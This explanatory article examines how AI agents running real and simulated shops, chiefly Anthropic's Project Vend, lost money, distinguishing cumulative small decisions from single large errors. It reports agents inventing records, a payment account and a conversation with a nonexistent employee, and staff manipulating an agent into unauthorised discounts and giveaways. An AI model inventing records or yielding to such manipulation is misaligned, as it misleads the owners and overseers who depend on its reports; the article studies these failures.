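# Small decisions and cumulative losses in businesses run by AI agents

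## How an AI agent runs a shop

A language model takes in text and produces text. An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools such as email, web search and price changes. The model writes a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the longer text and writes its next step. Since 2025 a few companies have put such agents in charge of small businesses with real money and customers, including office vending machines, a boutique in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and a batch of online businesses. Most of these ventures lost money at some stage. The losses might have come from many small choices that each looked reasonable, from a few big mistakes, or from costs that any manager would have had to pay. Telling these causes apart requires knowing who decides what in the business and what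 the agent can see when it decides.

### One sale, step by step

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, opened a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout, and an agent nicknamed Claudius ran it. Anthropic later made a video that follows an order for Swedish candy through the shop, and Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business* has the transcript.

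An employee orders the candy by asking the agent for it on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent searches the web for it and emails wholesalers about supply and price. In the shop's first month, according to Anthropic's June 2025 report *Project Vend*, the web search was real but the email tool could not reach the outside world. Nobody told the agent that Andon Labs was playing the wholesaler.

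Next the agent quotes the customer a price. At first, it could do this without seeing what the shop had paid for the item. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes an improved inventory system that always shows the agent this cost, and a browser for checking prices and delivery times on sellers' sites.

If the customer agrees, the agent orders the candy. Many setups include an *approval step* here, where a person must confirm an action, usually a purchase, before it takes effect. In the second phase of its office shop, Anthropic gave the agent no means of paying, so it always had to check with a human before buying. In a trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom in late 2025, the journalist Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, had to approve every purchase at first. *The Wall Street Journal Let AI Run An Office Vending Machine* (2025) reports that the second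 version of the setup let the agent place individual orders of up to $80 by itself, with a starting balance of $1,000. Twelve orders at that limit come to $960, so even with a cap on each order, the agent could spend nearly the whole balance on purchases that nobody checked.

Once the wholesaler ships the candy, the agent depends on people. It asks Andon Labs for help, and the company's staff collect the box, bring it to the office and load the machine. The agent's instructions required it to pay for this labour by the hour but allowed it to ask questions for free. At the Journal, Stern received the goods, stocked the machine and logged its contents herself. Her article, which To Vima reprinted, describes a cabinet with no sensors or door locks. The agent could track its stock only through her log and the touch screen where customers selected an item and paid. If somebody took a bag of chips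 without paying, the records would show one bag too many until a person counted the stock.

Once the candy is in the machine, the agent messages the customer, who picks it up and pays. In the second phase, the agent could also send a payment link and collect the money before ordering, which protects the shop from customers who never turn up. People at Andon Labs also had to handle refunds by hand, according to the company's *Safety Report* (2025).

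Last, the agent writes a note for later, recording the current balance, for example, or the cash it expects to receive, because it can't simply remember these things as a human shopkeeper often could.

### Memory and scaffolding

The *context window* is the text a model can take into account at one time. The agent must look up anything outside the window or do without it. Developers measure the window in tokens, chunks of text that average a little less than a word.

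In the Vending-Bench 2 simulation, a model runs an imaginary vending machine for a year and writes 60 to 100 million tokens, according to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. The summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the model's context window holds 69,000 tokens and that the software trims older text automatically. The window therefore has room for about a thousandth of the year's output. Much of that output is probably reasoning that nobody would want to keep, but it also includes orders and prices. The agent in the Stockholm café loses track of old orders once they drop out of the window. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, quotes Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs as saying that "she completely forgets what she has ordered in the past".

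Stored notes help only if the agent writes down the right thing and rereads it at the right moment. They can also be wrong. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes an agent that bought supplies for a Fortune conference and recorded some items as bought when they were not. An agent that later relies on such a note may make a decision that would be sensible if the note were true.

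Notes are one part of the *scaffolding*, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory and procedures that developers build around a model so that it can do a job. The first office shop had little scaffolding. Anthropic told the agent in writing that it owned a vending machine, that it should make a profit by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The instructions also stated the machine's capacity (about ten products per slot, with about thirty of each in storage) and asked the agent not to order far beyond that. For the second phase, Anthropic added software for tracking customers and suppliers, a tool for setting reminders, and a second agent, "Seymour Cash", which acted as chief executive and set sales targets for the first agent.

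Judging an agent's decision depends partly on its scaffolding. Pricing an item below cost is a plain blunder if the agent was shown the cost, but more forgivable if it would have had to look it up. Anthropic also kept changing the setup during the trial, with no clean break between phases, so it is not always clear which version of the shop a mistake came from.

### From a refrigerator to a store and a café

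The bigger businesses run on the same loop but involve more people. At Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, the agent is called Luna. Ryan's *Will AI Store Managers Be Better Than Human Ones?* reports that Luna has a company card, a phone number, email and internet access, and that it chose the shop's concept, set the prices, sourced the stock and hired the staff. Human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Andon Labs formally employs them. Andon Labs also signed the three-year lease before handing the space to Luna, as Blooloop's *Andon Market* notes, so Luna had no say in taking on the rent.

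The café's agent, Mona, handles ordering, finances, supplier contracts, the menu and hiring, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026). Baristas make and serve the coffee and get their instructions over Slack. Mona's own short instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly, and work out the operational details alone.

Agents seem to have needed fewer approvals as the businesses grew. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the voice of the boutique's agent, says that the agent makes most of the daily decisions on suppliers, prices and stock orders without human input, and takes broken tools and strategic doubts to "the Board". An agent's description of its own work is weak evidence (Andon Labs has documented agents that invented tools and colleagues), but it fits the company's account of the store and the café as businesses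 with no human decision-makers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rules for the online businesses of late 2026 allowed no human help, and that each business got a bank account, a debit card, payment processing, web hosting, a browser, email and the ability to start sub-agents.

### Margin and net worth

Two measures come up whenever somebody asks how such a business is doing. The *margin* on an item is its selling price minus what it cost the business. *Net worth* is cash plus the value of unsold stock, less what the business owes. Suppose a shop has $100 in cash, no debts and an agent that likes candy orders:

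| Event | Cash | Unsold stock, at cost | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Buys 20 bags at $2 each | $60 | $40 | $100 |
| Sells 10 bags at $3 | $90 | $20 | $110 |
| Sells 4 bags at $1.50 | $96 | $12 | $108 |
| Gives 1 bag away | $96 | $10 | $106 |
| The last 5 bags spoil | $96 | $0 | $96 |

Buying the candy doesn't change net worth, because the shop swaps $40 of cash for $40 of candy. The first ten sales make $1 each, and the next four lose 50 cents each. The biggest drop, $10, comes at the end, on a day when the agent did nothing. It happened because the agent had ordered twenty bags when fifteen would have been enough, but that order did not change net worth when the agent placed it.

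The bags might also stay edible but go out of fashion, so that nobody will pay more than $1 for one. A careful bookkeeper would then write them down, lowering their recorded value to $1 each, and net worth would fall by $5. If nobody writes them down, the shop keeps looking richer than it is. Debts can also make the shop look richer than it is. A customer who pays $3 in advance adds $3 to the cash, but the shop now owes the customer a bag of candy and has earned nothing until it delivers.

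Operators do not all publish the same figure. Anthropic charted the net value of its first office shop over time. Vending-Bench 2 counts only the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock adds nothing to the score. Newspapers covering the café have mostly reported its sales and how much of its budget was spent. The money spent is not all lost, since some of it may have bought goods that are still in the storeroom or kitchen.

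The agent also has to pay some costs whatever it decides. In Vending-Bench 2, it starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location, so it would run out of cash after 250 days if it bought and sold nothing.

### Who runs the trials, and why

Lukas Petersson and Emil Fröberg founded Andon Labs in 2023 under the name Vectorview, and its main customers are AI developers that want to know how well their models work unsupervised, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*. The Washington Times (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI among the companies it has worked with. Andon Labs expects AI to run whole organizations one day and doubts that human supervision will keep them safe. On its company page, Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, it calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". It therefore builds such organizations itself, starting with small ones, to look for problems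 before they can do widespread harm. By August 2025 it had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where it monitored how capable the agents were and how they misbehaved.

Anthropic's reasons overlap with these. Anthropic thinks a model's economic usefulness depends on whether it can work for days or weeks without human intervention, and that a vending business is a cheap way to test this. Andon Labs had already built its first simulated vending machine, so a physical one was the obvious next step. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, told the Journal that a vending machine is the simplest real-world version of a business. Anthropic also worried that agents that can reliably earn money might displace workers or raise funds for people with bad intentions.

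So neither company was mainly trying to run a good shop, which affects how the losses should be interpreted. Unlike a corner shop's customers, many of the customers worked at AI companies and enjoyed tricking the agent. Andon Labs counted several such attempts on most days at every location, and concedes that they make the trials somewhat less realistic. On the other hand, the trials were meant to find faults, so their operators had a reason to publish them that an ordinary business losing money would not have.

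### The trials

The table lists the main trials by date, with the simulation last. Andon Labs describes the online businesses on its own page, *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Two of the ventures have no end date. The boutique was still open in September 2026, when Slashdot published *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), and the café was still running in November, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

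| Trial | Operator | Model | Setting | Money at stake | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Office shop, San Francisco | The shop's starting balance (blank in the published instructions) | About a month, spring 2025 |
| Office vending machines | Andon Labs | Six models | Seven machines at AI and related companies | Each machine's own balance | Under way by August 2025 |
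| Project Vend, phase two | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 | Offices in San Francisco, New York and London | The shops' running balance | Several months, to late 2025 |
| Wall Street Journal newsroom | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Claude Sonnet 3.7, then 4.5 | Newsroom vending machine | $1,000 | Three weeks from mid-November 2025 |
| Andon Market | Andon Labs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at opening | Boutique, San Francisco | $100,000 budget, three-year lease | Open by April 2026, still open in September |
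| Andon Café | Andon Labs | Google Gemini | Café, Stockholm | Budget of just over $21,000 | From 18 April 2026, still running in November |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | Andon Labs | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | Fifteen online businesses, five per model | $1,000 per business | 77 hours from 30 November 2026 |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Andon Labs | More than 60 models | Simulated vending machine | $500, simulated | One simulated year per run |

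## What counts as a loss built up from small decisions

A loss is *cumulative* if it comes from many decisions, no single decision accounts for much of the total, and each decision was *individually plausible*. A decision is individually plausible if a competent manager who knew only what the agent could see at that moment might have approved it.

Once people agree on what counts as one decision, the number and size of the decisions are matters of arithmetic. Plausibility takes judgment, but it affects whether reviewing decisions one at a time can protect a shop from the loss. If an agent sells a $60 item for $5 because a customer asked nicely, a supervisor who looked at that sale alone would see the problem. If the agent takes $1.50 off a drink for a regular customer whose last order came late, the supervisor would probably let it pass. The supervisor would probably let the next such discount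 pass too, so the loss would build up even though every decision was reviewed.

A plausible decision can still be wrong. A sensible manager might approve a purchase that later loses money, and the loss doesn't make the approval unreasonable. Hindsight makes plausibility hard to judge fairly, so the best judge would be someone who sees the decision and the information behind it but not the outcome.

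### Concentration

*Concentration* is the share of the total loss that comes from the few most costly decisions. To work it out, list every decision that lost money, starting with the costliest, and choose a small number k:

concentration = loss from the k costliest decisions ÷ loss from all the decisions on the list

With k = 1, a concentration of 100% means one decision caused the whole loss, and a figure near zero means no decision mattered much by itself. There is no natural cut-off between the two. Anyone with full records can report the figure for several values of k and let readers judge.

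The total should count only losses, without subtracting profits. Suppose a shop's bad decisions cost it $1,000 and its good ones earned $700, leaving it down $300 for the month. A purchase that lost $240 is 24% of the losses but 80% of the $300. The 80% figure makes the purchase look decisive, even though the shop's other mistakes lost $760 and its good decisions offset most of that.

### Four shops that each lose $300

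Imagine four small shops, each with an agent in charge, that each lose $300 in 30 days.

| Shop | What happened | Share of loss from the costliest decision | Share from the ten costliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 discounts of $1.50 | 0.5% | 5% |
| B | One purchase that lost $240, and 40 discounts of $1.50 | 80% | 84.5% |
| C | One forgotten order, which left the shelves empty while costs of $10 a day ran on | 100% | 100% |
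| D | Sound choices, but takings fell $10 a day short of costs | No losing decision | No losing decision |

Shop A's loss is cumulative, provided the discounts were plausible, because each one accounts for only $1.50 of the $300. Shop B lost most of its money through one large error, and small decisions added $60. Shop C made a single mistake that kept losing money, although the loss on any one day would not have looked large.

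Shop D's loss has to be compared with a *baseline*, which is what a human manager or a simple rule would have earned or lost in the same business. If a good manager would also have lost $300 there, the agent's decisions cost nothing, so there is no loss to put into the formula. The shop may just be in a bad location. Somebody who searched its records and found no big mistake might wrongly blame many small ones. Showing that a loss was cumulative requires finding the small errors and adding them up, not just ruling out a large one.

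If each shop started with $1,000, each ends with $700, so the final balance doesn't distinguish them. A daily chart of net worth might not either. Shop A gives between six and seven discounts a day, which costs it about $10. Shops C and D also lose $10 a day. Shop B's purchase, like the candy order, leaves net worth unchanged at first, so the chart shows no sudden drop. Suppose the agent bought 30 gadgets and sold one a day, each for $8 less than it had paid. With $2 a day of discounts on top, shop B also loses $10 a day, and all four charts show the same straight line.

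A count of sales would distinguish shop C, which had none. Receipts showing the normal price, the price paid and the cost of each item would distinguish shop D from A and B. Shop B's loss should be attributed to the purchase of the gadgets, even though its receipts would show 30 sales at a loss of $8 each, which look like a string of small errors. Once the agent owned gadgets that nobody wanted at full price, selling them at a loss was the right decision, so the purchase was the last point at which it could have avoided the loss.

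The patterns matter because they call for different remedies. An approval step for purchases above $80 would at least have made somebody look at shop B's gadgets. It wouldn't help shop A, where every discount is far below that limit. Shop C needed a reminder to check its stock. Shop D needs lower costs or more customers, and if neither is possible, it should close, though that decision may not be up to the agent.

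### One decision or hundreds

Concentration depends on what counts as one decision, which makes the measure easy to abuse. Suppose a shop has a standing 25% discount on a $4 item. After 300 sales it has given up $300, assuming the customers would have paid full price. The concentration is 100% if adopting the discount counts as the decision, but a third of 1% if each sale counts as a separate one.

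A workable rule is to count a decision each time the agent considers the matter and could decide differently. If the agent enters the discount in the checkout software, which applies it automatically, it has made one decision with a running cost, much like shop C's forgotten order. If customers ask for a discount in chat and the agent agrees 300 times, it has made 300 decisions. Real cases can fall in between. Anthropic's first office shop had a 25% employee discount. The agent announced an end to its discount codes but was offering them again within days, so it made at least one new decision after the first.

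An agent's notes make decisions even harder to count. Suppose an agent writes "employees get 25% off" in its notes and consults them before each quote. It is then mostly following an earlier choice, as a shop assistant follows a price list, although the model produces a new answer each time and could in principle refuse. It is best to calculate the concentration of losses both ways, counting the discounts as one decision and then as many, and see whether the conclusion changes.

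The rule also has to stop anyone from splitting a large decision into small ones. If an agent with a spending limit on each order places twelve orders for the same metal cubes in one afternoon, it has made one large decision in twelve parts. Orders placed over several weeks, each in response to how the last batch sold, would be separate decisions.

Merging decisions can go too far, for example by counting shop A's loss as a single mistake, the failure to adopt a rule against discounts. The missing rule made the loss possible, but the loss reached $300 because the agent granted 200 discounts. A shop with no such rule that gave five discounts would have lost $7.50.

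### What the agent could have checked

In the first month of Anthropic's office shop, the AI agent running it sometimes quoted prices for metal cubes without doing any research, and some of those prices were below cost. Such a quote might look plausible given only the information the agent had, but a competent manager who didn't know the cost would probably have looked it up.

An agent should look something up when the check costs less than the loss it would prevent on average. Suppose a check costs 10 cents in computing, and one time in twenty the agent's guess at a snack's price is $1.50 too low. Skipping the check then costs 7.5 cents on average, so the agent is right not to check for a single snack. If a bad guess on a cube could lose $30, the same one-in-twenty chance costs $1.50 on average, and the agent should check.

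The calculation for the snack changes if the shop will sell 200 of them at that price. A single check would cover every sale, and skipping it costs $15 on average. So leaving a price unchecked can be reasonable for one sale but careless if the price will stand for a month. What the agent "could see" should therefore include anything a worthwhile check would have found, and the value of a check depends on how often the same decision will come up. In Anthropic's second phase, the developers took some of this judgment away from the agent by prompting it to double-check prices and delivery times whenever a customer requested a new product.

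The agent's own past decisions raise a similar problem. By the 150th discount, shop A has given away $225. A manager who sees only the customer at the counter might well approve the 151st, while one who also sees the running total would probably refuse, or at least ask why. If the agent could see the total, the later discounts stop being plausible. The early part of the loss is then cumulative and the later part comes from ignoring an obvious trend, though nobody could name the exact discount where one becomes the other.

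### Kahn's railway

Economists and philosophers wrote about acceptable steps that add up to an unacceptable result long before AI agents ran shops. The economist Alfred Kahn named the problem in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966). Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells his example, a passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York, in the 1950s. The train was the only reliable way to reach the town in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people often went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway couldn't earn enough to continue and closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of its passengers.

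Each passenger had only chosen how to travel on a particular day, never whether to have a railway at all. Kahn argued more generally that when a hundred customers' small choices lead to a large change in the market, those same customers might have voted against the change if asked.

This suggests a test for a shop. The loss has the structure Kahn described if the owner would have agreed to each discount separately but would not have agreed, at the start of the month, to give away $300 in discounts.

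The comparison between Kahn's travellers and the agent is limited, because no traveller could have saved the railway alone, whereas a shop's agent makes all the decisions and can change course at any time. The travellers are more like the shop's customers, each of whom wants a small discount and few of whom want the shop to close. The agent is in the railway's position, since it deals with everybody and can add up the effects.

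### Quinn's self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn found the same problem in the choices of one person, which is closer to the agent's case. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990; quoted in White, *The Problem of Self-Torture*, 2015), he imagined someone wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week, the wearer may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but he can compare settings further apart, and the high ones are terrible.

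Each week he seems to have every reason to take the money. If he always does, he ends up with $10 million and so much pain that he would give all the money back to return to zero. He prefers each setting to the one below it but also prefers the bottom setting to the top one, so his preferences form a loop. Quinn thought most people are in a milder version of this position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites his example of eating, where one more bite never makes a visible difference but a great many do.

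Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy replied in *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997), and Tenenbaum and Raffman explain their reply in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012). Suppose the wearer tries the settings in different orders and describes the pain each time. At one setting he might say "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time. At the next, the figures might be 96% and 4%. He can't feel the difference on any single occasion, but the record is evidence that the higher setting hurts a little more on average. Each step therefore adds some pain, and at some point $10,000 no longer makes up for it.

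Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, reaches a similar result without relying on reports of pain. A thousand people can each turn up a machine by one level, and a single victim feels the result. Elga compares two lotteries. One picks a level at random from 0 to 999, and the other picks from 1 to 1,000. If no single step makes the victim worse off, swapping the first lottery for the second can't either, since it only moves every possible result up by one level. But both lotteries give the same chance of every level from 1 to 999, so the swap just replaces a one-in-a-thousand chance of no discomfort (level 0) with an equal chance of horrible discomfort (level 1,000), which is plainly worse. Elga concludes that people can't hold both that no step makes the victim worse off and that any act sure to leave the victim no worse off is permissible.

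Tenenbaum and Raffman object to Arntzenius and McCarthy's reply, partly because it implies that some sensible choices are mistakes. If a certain step isn't worth the money, it isn't worth it even for somebody who will only ever receive that one offer. Yet it seems perfectly sensible to accept a large sum for a barely noticeable increase in pain. Tenenbaum and Raffman think a series of choices can be irrational even though no single choice in it is.

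### A dial and a till

A shop's losses are easier to measure than the pain in Quinn's case because money comes in units that anybody can count. The cost of a $1.50 discount is clear without the kind of statistical record needed for pain. If the losses add up to $300, some of the decisions must have lost money, and good receipts will show which ones. The reply to Quinn works well for a shop's money, though it may be open to dispute as an account of pain.

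In Quinn's story, the wearer knows exactly what he gains each week but can't feel what he loses. A shopkeeper who gives a discount, by contrast, knows what it costs but can only guess what the customer's goodwill is worth. That uncertainty makes each discount seem reasonable, since the customer might come back and the discount costs only $1.50.

The steps also affect each other more in a shop than with Quinn's dial, where the next offer comes whether or not the wearer turns it. A discount probably encourages the next request, especially in an office where customers can tell each other about it. But an agent can stop giving discounts tomorrow and may earn back what it lost, while the wearer can never turn the dial back.

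The comparison is most useful on the question of memory. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe an "amnesiac self-torturer", who gets the same offers but doesn't remember the earlier ones and has no reason to expect more. He ends up in the same agony, yet he seems to have acted reasonably given what he knew. An agent whose earlier discounts have dropped out of its context window is in a similar position, but it has less of an excuse because it knows that it runs a shop and that more customers will come. It may also have notes or sales records to consult.

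Quinn's own solution was to make a sensible plan at the start and keep to it. White objects that this doesn't explain what is wrong with somebody who never makes a plan and goes all the way to 1,000. He has broken no plan, but he has clearly gone wrong in a way that someone else without a plan who happens to stop in time has not. White proposes judging the choices by the plans it would have been reasonable to adopt, whether or not the person adopted one. This approach also works well for a shop. If a sensible manager would have set aside $50 a month for discounts, shop A had used up that budget by its 33rd discount, and the small size of each of the other 167 isn't enough to justify them.

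Counting is less straightforward when each decision carries a small risk of a large loss. Tenenbaum and Raffman use smoking as an example. On one account of how it causes cancer, each cigarette adds a little damage, while on another, each brings a small chance of a harmful mutation and most do nothing. Similarly, a shop that delivers goods before the customer has paid might have a 1% chance each time of losing $150. Each delivery would cost $1.50 on average, the same as one of shop A's discounts, and 200 of them would cost $300 on average. But in a typical month the books would show two losses of $150, for a concentration of 50%, and in about 13% of months they would show no loss at all. An owner who looked only at the two unpaid bills would put them down to bad luck. To see the pattern, the owner would also have to count the 198 paid deliveries.

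## Project Vend's first month: discounts, giveaways and metal cubes

The real shops lack the complete receipts that the four imaginary ones had. Anthropic published a chart of net worth, a list of mistakes and some anecdotes about its spring 2025 office shop, and journalists have added a few numbers. These are enough to estimate roughly how much of the loss came from one batch of metal cubes, but not to properly calculate how concentrated the losses were.

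### The shop and its customers

Claudius, an instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. It could also change prices in the checkout system, and Anthropic told it that it didn't have to stick to ordinary office snacks. The published part of its instructions contains no minimum margin or rule on discounts. Claudius had to set its own policy on both or operate without one.

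The agent's customers were Anthropic's own staff, who tried to make it misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. In June 2025 TIME, which saw the research before publication, reported that the agent refused to sell methamphetamine. Lewis-Kraus, in *What Is Claude?* (2026), a New Yorker article about Anthropic, writes that it also refused somebody who wanted broadswords and flails. So the agent could refuse requests that were obviously out of bounds, but a request for 10% off isn't obviously one of them.

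The agent did parts of the job well. It quickly found two sellers of Dutch products when an employee asked for Chocomel, a chocolate milk, and it set up a pre-order service for unusual items after another employee suggested one. But staff could take soft drinks for free from a fridge next to the shop, so even a good manager might have earned little from cola. Products that the company didn't give away, such as imported drinks and tungsten, were a better opportunity.

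### Reading the chart

The chart covers 13 March to 17 April 2025. Sherry, in *An AI Ran a Vending Machine for a Month* (2025), reads it as a fall from roughly $1,000 to around $770, while TIME puts the final figure at just under $800. The shop therefore lost about $200 to $230 in five weeks, a fifth of its starting value or slightly more.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* (2025), the shop's net worth declined after the agent bought a large number of metal cubes, recovered briefly, and then dropped sharply as the agent tried to boost sales. The sharp drop comes last in this account, so the shop probably ended the month at or near its lowest net worth. Anthropic attributes the steepest drop to the agent buying many metal cubes for more than it later sold them for. Lewis-Kraus dates this drop to a single day in April, when an accidental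 fire sale of tungsten cubes cut the shop's net worth by 17%.

A 17% loss would be $170 if the shop was still worth $1,000 that morning, or $153 if its value had already fallen to $900. The cubes therefore probably cost the shop $150 to $170 in a day, between two-thirds and 85% of the whole decline. Everything else together reduced net worth by only $30 to $80 in five weeks, or roughly $1 to $2 a day. Some of that may be the hourly fee that Andon Labs charged for restocking, which any manager would have had to pay.

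The 85% is an upper limit because it is the cubes' share of the net loss, after earnings from good sales had offset some of the losses. If the shop earned $150 on good sales, for example, its losing decisions cost $350 to $380 in total, and the cubes' share drops to between 40% and 50%. Nobody outside the project knows what the shop earned on good sales, or therefore which figure is closer.

Anthropic's explanation of the steepest drop is also a little puzzling, since buying stock doesn't normally change net worth. Anthropic may have valued the stock at the agent's selling prices, so that a loss appeared as soon as the shop owned cubes priced below cost. Or the drop may have come later, when the cubes sold, which fits the fire sale better. The same sudden drop could come from a single bad price in the first case or forty bad sales in one day in the second, so the shape of the line doesn't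 show how many mistakes the agent made.

### The choices one by one

Some of the agent's mistakes lowered the shop's net worth, while others were missed gains, which don't appear on the chart. The table lists a judgment on each choice, and the reasons follow.

| Choice | Individually plausible? | Loss or missed gain |
|---|---|---|
| Discount codes for staff who asked | Often | Missed gain, or a loss where the price fell below cost |
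| Prices cut after the quote | Often | The same |
| Accepting codes that customers had made up | No | Loss, if the price fell below cost |
| Free items | A bag of chips, perhaps; a tungsten cube, no | Loss of the item's full cost |
| Cube prices quoted without checking the cost | No | Loss on most cubes |
| Coke Zero at $3.00 beside a free fridge | Only until a customer pointed it out | Mostly money tied up in cans |
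| One price rise in response to demand | Yes | A gain; the missed gains were on other products |
| No sale of Irn-Bru at $100 | No | Missed gain of up to $85 |
| Sending customers to a Venmo account that didn't exist | No | Loss, if payments went astray |

Whether a discount causes a loss depends on the margin. With 25% off, the candy that costs $2 and sells for $3 goes for $2.25, so the shop still makes 25 cents a bag, 75 cents less than at full price. If the agent had priced the candy at $2.50, the discount would have brought it down to $1.88, and the shop would have lost 12 cents a bag. A shop that gives 25% off must price an item at least a third above cost to avoid losing money on it. TIME reports that the codes did lead the agent to sell various products at a loss.

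Kevin Troy, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that the agent often gave in to appeals to fairness. A customer would complain that a colleague had a discount code and he didn't. The complaint was reasonable, and a manager might well have given him a code too, so each code made the next request more plausible. The best time to stop was before issuing the first code, even though that code alone would have cost almost nothing.

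Anthropic found that the agent also let many other people use the codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. A discount is supposed to win a sale the shop might otherwise lose, and these customers had already asked for the item and received a price, so the shop probably gained little. However, many shops honour a coupon that a customer forgot to mention, and a supervisor who saw one such case would probably let it pass.

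Accepting codes that customers invented is harder to excuse. Lewis-Kraus reports that one worker got 100% off this way. A manager would at least have checked the code against a list of those the shop had issued. If the agent had no such list, it should have made one before accepting any codes.

In the video transcript from Learning Library, an employee recalls persuading the agent that he or she was Anthropic's "preeminent legal influencer" and getting a 10% discount code for followers. Paying for referrals is ordinary marketing, but when somebody bought something expensive and mentioned the code, the agent gave the influencer a free tungsten cube. That would have made sense only if the profit on the sale, after the discount, exceeded the cost of the cube. Other employees then claimed to be influencers too, or found other ways to get coupons. The employee thinks the shop went "into the red"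 after this, which must mean that it started losing money, since it still had more than $700 at the end of the charted period.

In November 2025 Logan Graham told CBS News that a member of his team had tricked the agent out of $200 by claiming that it had promised a discount earlier. A loss of that size would exceed the steepest drop on the chart, which Anthropic blames on metal cubes. The trick therefore probably happened after 17 April, outside the first month, unless most of the $200 was profit that the shop never collected.

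The agent's mistake with the Coke Zero was stocking it at all. Cutting the $3.00 price would not have helped much, because customers could get the drink free from the fridge. The agent may not have known about the fridge at first, but it changed nothing after a customer told it. The loss was probably small, because unsold cans keep for months and hold most of their value. Fresh food spoils sooner. When Lewis-Kraus visited in May, after the charted period, the shop's stock included a bag of potatoes going mouldy.

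The agent raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased the price of Sumo Citrus, a large mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95. The increase was sensible and would have brought in an extra $22.50 on 50 fruits. The agent missed gains on the other popular items by leaving their prices unchanged. None of those decisions was an obvious mistake on its own, since most shops keep a price the same on most days.

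A customer offered the agent $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online. The agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It might have doubted that the offer was serious, given how often the staff joked with it, but it could have asked for the money first. The shop missed a profit of up to $85, less delivery and labour, which is about two-fifths of its total loss that month. This missed profit doesn't appear in the chart of the shop's net worth, so anyone who counts only the falls in net worth will overlook one of the agent's most expensive replies.

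For a time, the agent told customers to pay into a Venmo account that it had made up. As with the forgotten order at shop C, one false detail kept causing trouble until somebody corrected it. Lewis-Kraus names the invented account as one cause of the shop's cash-flow problems, but neither he nor Anthropic gives an amount. If customers noticed that the account didn't exist and paid properly later, the mistake only delayed their payments.

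On 31 March and 1 April, the agent invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, threatened to find another restocking service, and told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blazer. It never switched services, and no account mentions a lost sale or a wrong payment, so the episode probably cost the shop little or nothing.

### The discount that came back

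The agent offered Anthropic employees 25% off, and an employee asked what the point was when "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". Shops usually offer one group a discount to attract people who wouldn't pay full price, while still charging everyone else full price. When almost every customer is in that group, the discount is just a price cut. If all the employees used it and customers spent similar amounts, the shop's average price would fall by 24.75%.

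The agent called this an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced that it would simplify its prices and get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

This comes close to the test drawn from Kahn's railway example, in which an owner would approve each discount but reject the total. The agent granted discounts when customers asked one at a time, but rejected them when an employee asked about the policy as a whole. The employee's question was useful because it presented the whole policy at once, which a request for a single discount doesn't do.

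Whether the later discounts were plausible depends on why the agent went back to offering them. Its decision to stop may have dropped out of the context window without being saved in its notes. Each new request would then have looked the same as before, as it does to Tenenbaum and Raffman's amnesiac, and the real mistake would be failing to write the decision down. Or the agent may still have had access to the decision and granted the discounts anyway, in which case no competent manager would have approved them.

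Anthropic's remarks support both explanations. The company describes learning and memory as substantial problems in this trial, but it also suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too quick to grant requests. The agent's notes from those days would help decide between the two. If the notes included the new policy and the agent read it before quoting a price, forgetting was not the cause.

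In either case, pointing out the mistake once was not enough to protect this shop from it.

### One error or forty

An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a metal so dense that a one-inch block feels surprisingly heavy. Colleagues joined in, and ordering cubes from a refrigerator became an office meme. The agent began to treat "specialty metal items" as a line of business. According to TIME, it then ordered around 40 tungsten cubes and sold most of them at a loss.

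The argument for calling this one error is that the shop made a single decision, to place that order, and the order was large for the shop's size. With about $1,000, the shop could not have spent more than $25 each on 40 cubes unless customers had paid in advance. Even at $12 each, the order would have used nearly half its money. A supervisor who stopped the order and asked what the agent planned to charge could have prevented the whole loss. On this view, the cubes are like shop B's gadgets, and the sales at a loss were only consequences of a bad purchase.

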